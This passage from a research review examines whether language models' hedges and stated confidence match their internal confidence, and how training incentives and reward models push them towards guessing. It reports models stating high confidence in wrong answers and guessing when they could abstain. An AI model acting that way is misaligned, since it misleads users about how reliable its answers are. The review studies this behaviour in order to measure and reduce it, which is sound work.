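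Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 16 models and ten datasets that included mathematics, science and common sense. Without a special prompt, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of five prompts for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The prompt's wording made little difference, whether it asked for precise hedging, for genuine confidence or for hedging "as a human would". Within a model family, larger models did slightly better. Twelve more elaborate strategies, such as a persona, a promised reward or worked examples with reasoning, added at most about 0.08.

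Some of these scores are lower than the definition seems to allow. If every bin contains answers and each answer makes one claim, cMFG can't fall below 0.2, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset and Tulu3-70B scored 0.13 on another. Counting empty bins as zeros would explain these scores. A model whose internal confidence never drops below 0.6 would leave six of the ten bins empty, so it could then score at most 0.4, even if its wording matched its confidence perfectly.

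Liu and colleagues also compared cMFG with the ECE of internal confidence across datasets. The correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.58 depending on the model, so a model's internal confidence isn't reliably better calibrated on datasets where its wording is more faithful.

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues reported that state-of-the-art models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 and concluded that expressed uncertainty is only weakly aligned with internal confidence. The weak correlations support that conclusion, but a model with no alignment could also score in that range.

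### Telling a model that it knows itself

The most successful prompts so far also come from *MetaFaith*. Liu and colleagues drew on *metacognition*, the awareness and control of one's own thinking. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts from three recipes. The first tells the model to reflect on its confidence before it answers. The second describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty. The third adds to that description a list of hedges with the probability people attach to each, such as 0.92 for "almost certain". They used 20 versions of each recipe so that the results wouldn't depend on one particular wording.

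Prompts of the third kind raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no prompt and by up to 0.24 over a plain request to hedge. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the plain request, and human raters preferred the new responses in 83% of comparisons. On PopQA, the researchers also tested the list and the description separately:

| Model | Plain request to hedge | List of hedges only | Self-description only | Both |
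|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

(The ranges cover the prompts written by the two models.)

The list of hedges alone achieves at least half of the gain in every model, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the metacognitive description is crucial because scores drop without it. The list's probabilities come from the same survey that guided the judge's scale, so the list effectively gives the model the grading scale. That may be good for users, who need "likely" to mean what they think it means, but it doesn't require the model to detect anything about its own state.

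The best score in the table is 0.75, which a model could also reach by calling every answer "about even". The prompts may well do more than make models hedge every answer equally. Checking this would require measuring decisiveness at each level of internal confidence, or at least the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, before and after the prompt.

### Do hedges have a private meaning?

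All of these scores are based on how people interpret hedges. But a model might use hedges in its own consistent way, such as saying "perhaps" only when its internal confidence is 0.9. A listener who learned this usage could then recover the model's confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets.

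A hedge's *marker internal confidence* is the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where that hedge appears, calculated separately for each model and dataset. Internal confidence again comes from repeated samples. The study treats sentences without a hedge as a separate category and excludes hedges that appear fewer than ten times.

Such a code would need each hedge to mean the same thing across datasets. Within a dataset, a hedge's average internal confidence predicted the internal confidence of new sentences with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the average came from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. This is partly because the same hedge tended to go with lower internal confidence on harder datasets. In several models, the correlation between a hedge's internal confidence and the model's accuracy on the dataset was above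 0.6.

Different hedges would also need different meanings, and here the results are worse. The study measures spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For GPT-5, the spread between different hedges in the same dataset was 0.16, and the spread of a single hedge across datasets was 0.18, so knowing the dataset was about as informative about the model's confidence as knowing the hedge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.08 and 0.11. Its hedges were among the most stable, but largely because they all stood for nearly the same confidence.

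When sentences without a hedge are included, Qwen3-32B's ranking of hedges is similar across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Leaving those sentences out reduces the correlation to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it falls from 0.86 to 0.39. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, is an exception and stays at about 0.78. Most of the models examined this way therefore distinguish between hedging and not hedging, but their choice of hedge indicates little that carries over to another dataset.

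The study also tried a metacognitive prompt on four models. The spread between hedges fell in all of them, from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B. A drop would be expected if the prompt mainly makes models hedge more without making their hedges more informative, but the result isn't conclusive because the measure gives a rare hedge the same weight as a common one.

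### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and users may read the hesitations in it as signs of doubt. Comparing whole samples doesn't work well here. Two chains for the same problem can take different routes, with no matching steps to compare. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (June 2026) therefore splits the chain at blank lines and scores every step, using a judge for decisiveness and three alternative estimates of internal confidence. (Whether the chain reveals what actually produced the answer is a separate question, for a later section.)

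The first estimator, Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), starts from the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. It uses hidden states from the final layer to pick out the tokens most closely related to the previous step, then combines their probabilities into a confidence for the current step. The running confidence is updated by giving 40% weight to the current step and 60% to the previous running value. If the running value is 0.9 and the new step has 0.5, the result is 0.74, so a sudden drop in confidence shows up only gradually. The study classes RCC as a representation-based method, but the hidden states only determine which tokens count, and the confidence itself comes from token probabilities.

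DeepConf, the second estimator, averages the negative log-probabilities of the five most probable candidates for each token. When the model strongly favours one candidate, the other four have tiny probabilities, so the average is large. The study averages these values over the step, divides by 8, and caps the result at 1.

The third estimator adapts repeated sampling through *prefix conditioning*. For a given step, the question and all earlier steps stay fixed, and the model generates ten new continuations of up to 200 tokens. A small judge model checks whether the original step is consistent with each continuation, and the confidence is the share that are consistent. To limit computation, the study samples at most 20 steps per chain, always including the first and last. A check with up to 100 steps gave nearly the same averages.

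Fixing the earlier steps solves the matching problem, but the confidence in each later step then leaves out any uncertainty about the steps before it. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two readings of a question in its first step, and that choice determines the next nine steps. The first step gets a confidence of 0.5 and the others get 1, for an average of 0.95. Sampling whole answers would give 0.5.

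The study also replaces cMFG with a variant, cMFG*, because a chain's average confidence tends to fall in a narrow range, which would leave many fixed bins empty. It sorts the chains by confidence into bins with equal numbers of chains and weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers. The result is an average over the range of confidence that the model uses.

This removes the penalty for empty bins, but it raises the score that an uninformative model can get. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 and every step sounds 0.8 sure, cMFG* is 0.9. If every step sounds completely certain, it is still 0.8. So a cMFG* of 0.75 isn't comparable with a cMFG of 0.75 and may reflect a weaker connection between wording and confidence.

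The main comparison covers two models on five datasets, which range from competition mathematics to legal reasoning:

| Model | cMFG* with RCC | cMFG* with DeepConf | cMFG* with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.660 |

The smaller model scores higher on faithfulness with two estimators and lower with the third. The scores hardly depend on accuracy, which is desirable in a measure of faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1-8B solved 63% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 6% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, but its DeepConf score was 0.79 on both.

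The prompts that had helped other models largely failed. The study asked the models to express confidence "based solely on your OWN perception", both with and without a prompt from *MetaFaith*. Combining the two prompts raised DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME from 63% to 77%, but cMFG* barely changed. Across both models, all five datasets and all three estimators, neither version raised cMFG* by more than 0.018 or lowered it by more than 0.033.

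Differences in how certain the models sounded at the start may explain this. The models in *MetaFaith* began by sounding certain of nearly everything, so any general softening of their language would raise cMFG. The reasoning models already sounded doubtful, with an average decisiveness between 0.54 and 0.83 depending on the dataset, so only a closer match between wording and confidence could have raised their scores much, and the prompts didn't produce one.

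Training a model to reason can make the mismatch worse. The study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of the same base model fine-tuned on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning version had a decisiveness of 0.46, against 0.80 for the ordinary model. Its internal confidence, measured by RCC, was slightly higher (0.89 against 0.84), and its cMFG* was lower (0.53 against 0.82). The study concludes that reasoning training made the model sound more cautious without making it less confident.

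Some of that drop may come from how the judge scores decisiveness. Yona and colleagues defined decisiveness as the probability a reader would give to a claim, but this judge rates how assertive a whole step sounds. An example in its instructions gives a score of 0.011 to a pair of questions beginning "Are you open to changing your view?" Reasoning chains are full of questions and remarks like "wait, let me check", which lower the average decisiveness even though they make no claim. The judge is also less accurate on longer text, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.63, compared with 0.88 on short answers.

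### How much depends on the estimator

The clearest test of the measure is to hold the text fixed and change only the estimator. The June 2026 study does this with a QwQ-32B reasoning chain about whether a sentence from a legal opinion overrules an earlier decision. The chain's decisiveness is 0.565 with every estimator.

| Estimator | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.747 |
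| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| Sampling | 0.880 | 0.615 |

The estimators also give different results for the direction of the error. With RCC, internal confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of all cases and fell short of it in 27%, so the models mostly expressed less confidence than they had. With sampling, the figures were 46% and 45%.

Liu and colleagues found even larger differences. Llama-3.1-8B had a cMFG of 0.59 on PopQA when they estimated its confidence from repeated samples. Its score was 0.21 when they used the probability of the whole answer, and 0.13 when they asked the model to assess its answer and used the probability it put on "True". They chose sampling for their main experiments partly because the alternatives agreed poorly with the model's wording. This is an awkward reason, since they set out to measure agreement with the wording.

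DeepConf's correlation with decisiveness across steps was 0.445, compared with 0.210 for RCC and 0.163 for sampling. But DeepConf uses the probabilities of the same text that the judge reads, and these reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. Its higher correlation may therefore come partly from style.

#### A gap needs a common scale

Subtracting internal confidence from decisiveness makes sense only if 0.8 means the same on both scales. One can argue that it does with repeated sampling, because both numbers are probabilities, although of different things. DeepConf, by contrast, is an average of logarithms divided by a constant that the researchers chose after looking at the range of values in preliminary experiments.

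If the model puts 0.99 on its first choice at every token in a step and divides the rest equally among the next four, the average negative log-probability of the five candidates is 4.8. Dividing by 8 gives a confidence of 0.60. If the step is a flat statement with a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is only 0.60, although the model was nearly certain of every token. Dividing by 6 instead would give 0.80. With 0.9999 on the first choice, the confidence would be 1. The formula also gives misleading scores when the model is very uncertain. If the model were split evenly among a hundred candidates, the top five would have 0.01 each and the confidence would be 0.58, about the same as in the first case. Such flat distributions are probably rare, but the choice of constant affects every DeepConf score, including QwQ-32B's 0.759.

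Rank correlation avoids this problem because, like AUROC, it depends only on order. For the same reason, it can't detect wording that is too confident throughout. Reporting both rank correlation and the gap would be more informative than reporting either alone.

Sampling arguably has a more natural scale, but it is noisy. If the true confidence is 0.5, an estimate from 20 samples is off by 0.09 on average, and one from ten samples by 0.12. Even a model whose wording matched its confidence perfectly would score that much lower on faithfulness by chance. This noise may be one reason sampling gave the lowest scores for both reasoning models.

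#### Consistent and wrong

One problem in the June 2026 study describes a logbook that belongs in the passenger cabin of a plane. Emily moves it to the cockpit dashboard, and the model must say where her colleague Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly chose the dashboard after three reasoning steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B went back and forth over 147 steps and correctly chose the cabin, with a sampling confidence of 0.535.

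QwQ-32B's stated confidence matched its internal confidence, but the model was wrong. DeepSeek-R1-8B's figure is less convincing as a measure of confidence. A long chain of reasoning has many points where the next step could reasonably have been different, and each one lowers the average, even if nearly all the routes would have led to the same answer. The estimate then measures how predictable the reasoning was rather than how confident the model was in its answer.

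## How overconfident are models when asked, and what in training causes it?

Most models state high confidence whether or not they are right. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to count objects and say how sure it was. When it stated 100% confidence, it was right about half the time. They then instructed it to be very cautious and "assign low confidence to most of your answers". With that prompt, answers at 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and answers at 10% were right about 10% of the time. The model could evidently recognise some of its doubtful answers, but its stated confidence didn't reflect this under the ordinary prompt.

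### From token probabilities to stated numbers

Early work measured calibration using token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given a suitable prompt. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, summarises two later papers that asked models to state their confidence as a number. Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that chat models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it was still too high. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of asking and found that miscalibration persisted across them.

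The advantage of stated numbers over token probabilities now looks less general. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models that answered without a chain of thought. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, while stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. Tian and colleagues measured calibration rather than separation, so both results can hold. In reasoning models, the probability of the final answer token is less useful because the chain of thought has usually determined the answer by then. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of seven comparisons in these models.

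### Recent measurements

Small models barely vary their confidence. Cacioli put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, and it stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Only 57.2% were right, so it was overconfident by roughly 40 percentage points. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than guessing would (AUROC 0.554).

Reasoning models vary their confidence more, but still far too little to match their accuracy. Xi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 27% on EntityQuestions and 7% on SimpleQA, while the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.18 to 0.53 and 0.66. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence fell by only about 18 points between TriviaQA and SimpleQA, from 91% to 73%, while its accuracy fell by 66.

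Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. Their ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
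| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

GPT-5-nano has a slightly lower ECE than Gemini 3 Flash because it states lower confidence, even though its answers are less accurate. When Wang and colleagues discarded each model's least confident answers step by step, the accuracy of the remaining answers averaged 18% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for Gemini 3 Flash.

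Humanity's Last Exam probably exaggerates overconfidence, because its makers selected questions that leading models of the time got wrong. The figures also predate the newest models, so they show that severe overconfidence was still common at the start of 2026, but not how overconfident models are now.

### Willingness to guess

A widely cited test of newer models, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, instead counts how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. In autumn 2026 the firm found that leading models differ widely in how often they do this.

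The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but it doesn't depend on stated confidence. The rate is 100% for a model that answers everything and states 5% confidence in each wrong answer, yet low for one that nearly always abstains but states 99% confidence in its few errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model can always be wrong and still have no calibration error if it states 0% confidence every time.

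In their data, this rate also depends heavily on the prompt. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the other 63.2%, so it guessed on 25% of the questions it didn't get right. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit and asked for a best guess, the same model, with the same knowledge, declined just 1.5%, and the rate rose to 98%.

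### What pretraining leaves behind

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. The training loss penalises a model for putting low probability on the text that actually follows. If the model consistently gave a group of likely texts too much total probability, scaling that probability down would reduce the loss, so training tends to correct the error. They reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

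A calibrated model can still make false statements. If it has never seen someone's birthday, the best it can do is spread its probability over the calendar, and almost any date it samples will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. They use a model's own probabilities to classify statements as valid or false, with equal numbers of each. If the model is calibrated, the rate at which it generates false statements is at least about twice its error rate on that classification task.

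For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they derive a more concrete lower bound on the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. That share is a standard estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

At this stage the model's uncertainty is in its probabilities and may not show in its wording. A date sampled at 1% probability reads like one sampled at 99%. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of giving the 1% date, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that such errors are avoidable because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages abstaining.

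### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Suppose a model has probability *q* of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, answering scores *q* on average and abstaining scores 0. Even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know."

Now suppose the model also states a confidence *s*. The reward doesn't depend on *s*, so the expected reward for a given answer is *q* whether *s* is 0.1 or 1. Reinforcement learning makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, so it doesn't systematically favour any value of *s*. The stated confidence can still drift, because the parameters that produce it also produce the answers, but the reward doesn't train it to match *q*.

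A penalty for errors changes when a model should answer. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining still earns 0, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, so answering beats abstaining only when *q* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
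| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, a model has to learn whether its chance of being right is above 0.75, but it has no incentive to state that chance accurately. The reward creates that incentive only if it depends on the model's stated confidence, as rewards with a calibration term do.

Kalai and colleagues mainly blame benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models and choose training methods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an honest but unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors may score 5 or 6. The same incentive to guess can also act on a model directly during training. Xi and colleagues describe a right-or-wrong reward as a common way to train reasoning models.

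Whether OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini was less accurate, at 16.0%, but o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

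Looking only at accuracy can also lead a developer to reject a remedy for overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy in all four models, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 in GPT-5. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, however, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

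### Does changing the reward change the behaviour?

If this account is right, rewarding models for abstaining should make them abstain more often. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty and 0 for an error. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduces errors without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

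These experiments support the argument, but they also suggest that incentives don't fully determine a model's behavior. Under the first reward, abstaining always earns 1 and answering earns only *q*, so the best policy is never to answer, but Qwen3-8B still answered nearly half of the PopQA questions.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which aims to test and extend Kalai and colleagues' argument, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to calibrate its confidence about as well as frontier models. Among several frontier models, higher accuracy didn't go with better calibration. Calibration therefore seems to need its own training.

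It is less clear whether models respond when a prompt only states the stakes. Kalai and colleagues suggest writing the scoring rule into each question, and the four frontier models they tested abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose. But the models still didn't abstain enough, since at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

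Wang and colleagues varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that the models' confidence and rate of abstention barely changed. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. The two studies used different models and questions and described the scoring differently, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree.

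Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. They tested this by accepting an answer only when the model's stated confidence was at least *L* / (1 + *L*), instead of letting the model decide whether to abstain. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Even with this rule, none of the ten models reached 0, the score for abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 10, the rule accepts answers with a stated confidence of 0.91 or higher, and too many of those were wrong, so the stated confidence was still too high to rely on.

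### Preference training favours high numbers

Right-or-wrong scoring explains only why stated confidence goes uncorrected. Training on human preferences offers a reason why it is too high rather than too low. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) attributes to DeVilling the philosophical criticism that this process rewards sounding fluent and assertive over having grounds for what is asserted.

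Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor high stated confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with one response marked as better, and appended random confidence scores, from 7 to 10 for high and from 0 to 3 for low. When they gave the same response both a high and a low score, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward. This happened even with the worse responses, for which low confidence would have been more appropriate. When the researchers put high confidence on the worse response and low confidence on the better one, the reward models rated the worse response higher much more often than they did without the scores.

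Leng and colleagues gave two language models a multiple-choice test of common sense before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence was spread over the scale before training and concentrated near the top afterwards. In a further experiment on six datasets, ordinary preference training generally improved accuracy but raised ECE and lowered AUROC.

A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the reward model's effect, since other things change during training. Leng and colleagues therefore altered the reward model, training it to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. Language models trained with it were better calibrated. For Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, ECE was 6.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary preference training, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. A control run that included the same requests for confidence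 but kept the original reward model did worse. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias contributes to overconfidence, at least in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger companies don't publish their reward models, so it is uncertain how strongly the same bias affects their language models.

The source of the bias is also unclear. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models can't have learned the bias directly from people's reactions to such scores. They may have generalised from a preference for assured wording, or treated a low confidence score as a sign of a poor response.

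### Does the number predict being right or standing by the answer?

Training could make stated confidence too high without stopping it from tracking correctness. Kumaran tested whether it tracks correctness at all. In the first phase, a model answers a question and rates its confidence without knowing what will follow. In the second, it sees its answer again and must either submit it to a fictitious user or abstain.

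Kumaran then used the same confidence ratings to predict whether the model would submit its answer and whether that answer was right. Across eight models, including four reasoning models, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for submission than for correctness. For token probabilities in the non-reasoning models, the difference was only 0.015. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had found a related pattern in four models, where stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones but still helped to predict abstention.

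The difference alone doesn't prove much, as Kumaran points out. If a model's stated confidence is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever that confidence is below 0.7, then stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly it predicts correctness.

Kumaran also removed from the stated confidence everything that token probabilities could predict. In the non-reasoning models, what remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. Conversely, the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence couldn't predict still separated right from wrong answers, with a median of 0.69.

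Kumaran takes this to rule out the noisy-estimate explanation, because leftover noise should predict neither outcome. But the noise would predict abstention if the model used the same noisy estimate to decide. The model decides in a separate pass, however, so random variation in the rating wouldn't carry over. Something in how the model evaluates its answer must therefore recur in both the rating and the decision, and in these tests it has little to do with whether the answer is right.

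Hidden states in Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. Just after the answer, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with 0.66. Before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Kumaran also steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so this part of the signal influences the decision as well as predicting it.

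These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because stated confidence can predict *which* answers a model will withhold under one prompt even if the model doesn't withhold more of them when the penalty rises.

A stated 90% is therefore better read as a sign that the model would submit the answer than as a 90% chance that the answer is right. It still gives some information about correctness, since models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every test. But it may be a fairly faithful report of the model's readiness to submit an answer, which is a different internal quantity from the confidence researchers estimate from token probabilities or repeated samples.

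Kumaran's experiments don't identify what in training produces this signal. Kumaran suggests that training may reward caution and abstention without tying them closely to correctness. This is plausible because rewarding abstention or penalizing errors affects whether the model answers, without training the confidence number it states. A model that was never trained to state accurate confidence might then base the number on its learned tendency to answer or abstain.

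## Do a model's hidden states hold a better estimate than the one it states?

If a model's stated confidence of 90% mostly reflects its readiness to submit an answer, we need a better estimate of its chance of being right. Researchers have looked for one by using probes on the model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct. On factual questions, these probes are much better calibrated than stated confidence, but researchers disagree about whether they detect self-knowledge.

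### How to build a correctness probe

Xi and colleagues built probes for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They first had each model answer about 10,000 TriviaQA questions, writing a chain of thought before each answer. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compared the answers with the answer key and labelled each one right or wrong. An audit of 200 answers found one wrong label.

For each response, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the reasoning is finished but the answer isn't written yet. By then, the attention heads have had the chance to bring in information from the question and the whole chain of thought. In Qwen3-14B, this hidden state is a vector *h* of 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

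*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise a loss, which is −ln *p* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. A reading of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Like the Brier score, this loss is strictly proper, which means its expected value is lowest only when the reading equals the true probability.

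With 5,120 weights and only about 10,000 examples, a probe can learn patterns that hold by chance in its training data. *Regularisation* counters this by penalising large weights. The researchers used separate TriviaQA questions to choose the penalty's strength and the layer to probe, which was layer 24 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. They then froze the probe and tested it on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions and 1,000 questions from each of three other datasets.

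Sarfati and colleagues checked their mathematics probes for chance patterns by training the same kind of probe on random labels, and AUROC fell to about 0.5. It fell to about the same level when they shuffled the hidden states so that each label went with the wrong response.

Miao and Ungar fitted their probe to the model's empirical accuracy on each question, using linear regression with the same kind of penalty. They took the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the prompt didn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.80 with binned accuracy. On test questions, their best probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy.

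### Factual questions

These are the results of Xi and colleagues for Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Ministral-3-8B showed the same pattern, with ECE falling from 0.247 to 0.023 on TriviaQA and from 0.627 to 0.043 on EntityQuestions. The probe beat stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and the Brier score for both models on all four datasets.

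This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 10,000 graded answers, while the stated confidence is unadjusted. Comparing the probe with the rescaled stated confidence is fairer. The probe's higher AUROC is evidence that the hidden states hold information missing from the stated confidence. So is its average ECE on the other three datasets, which was 0.056, about a fifth of the figure for the rescaled stated confidence. Its low ECE on TriviaQA is not evidence of this, because the rescaled stated confidence was equally well calibrated there.

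The researchers also fitted a classifier to each response's length, stated confidence, token probability and number of hesitations. This classifier had an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.70 on the other datasets, where the probe averaged 0.81. The hidden states therefore contain information about correctness that these four simpler features don't contain.

The probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions, even though accuracy there was only 27%. A shift in the base rate can spoil calibration, but it doesn't have to. If the new dataset has more questions of a kind that the probe already scores at 0.1, and about 10% of those answers are still right, the probe's average score falls along with the accuracy.

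The figure of 0.014 is probably partly luck. On the validation questions, 40 versions of the Qwen3-14B probe had Brier scores within 0.005 of the best. The worst of them had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions and 0.164 on NQ-open. Even these are far below the ECE of the stated confidence, so the main result doesn't depend on which of these versions is used.

### Forecasts and mathematics

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. A typical question is where a court will hold a rapper's first hearing, and most prompts include summaries of news articles. The prompt also explains the Brier score and tells the model to maximise its reward. Even so, forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true 44%.

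Their probe for this model combines the hidden states at all tokens up to the end of the reasoning. It computes two sets of learned features at each token, multiplies them in pairs and averages the products, which captures how features vary together. The researchers also tested probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, with somewhat different prompts and probe designs.

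| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

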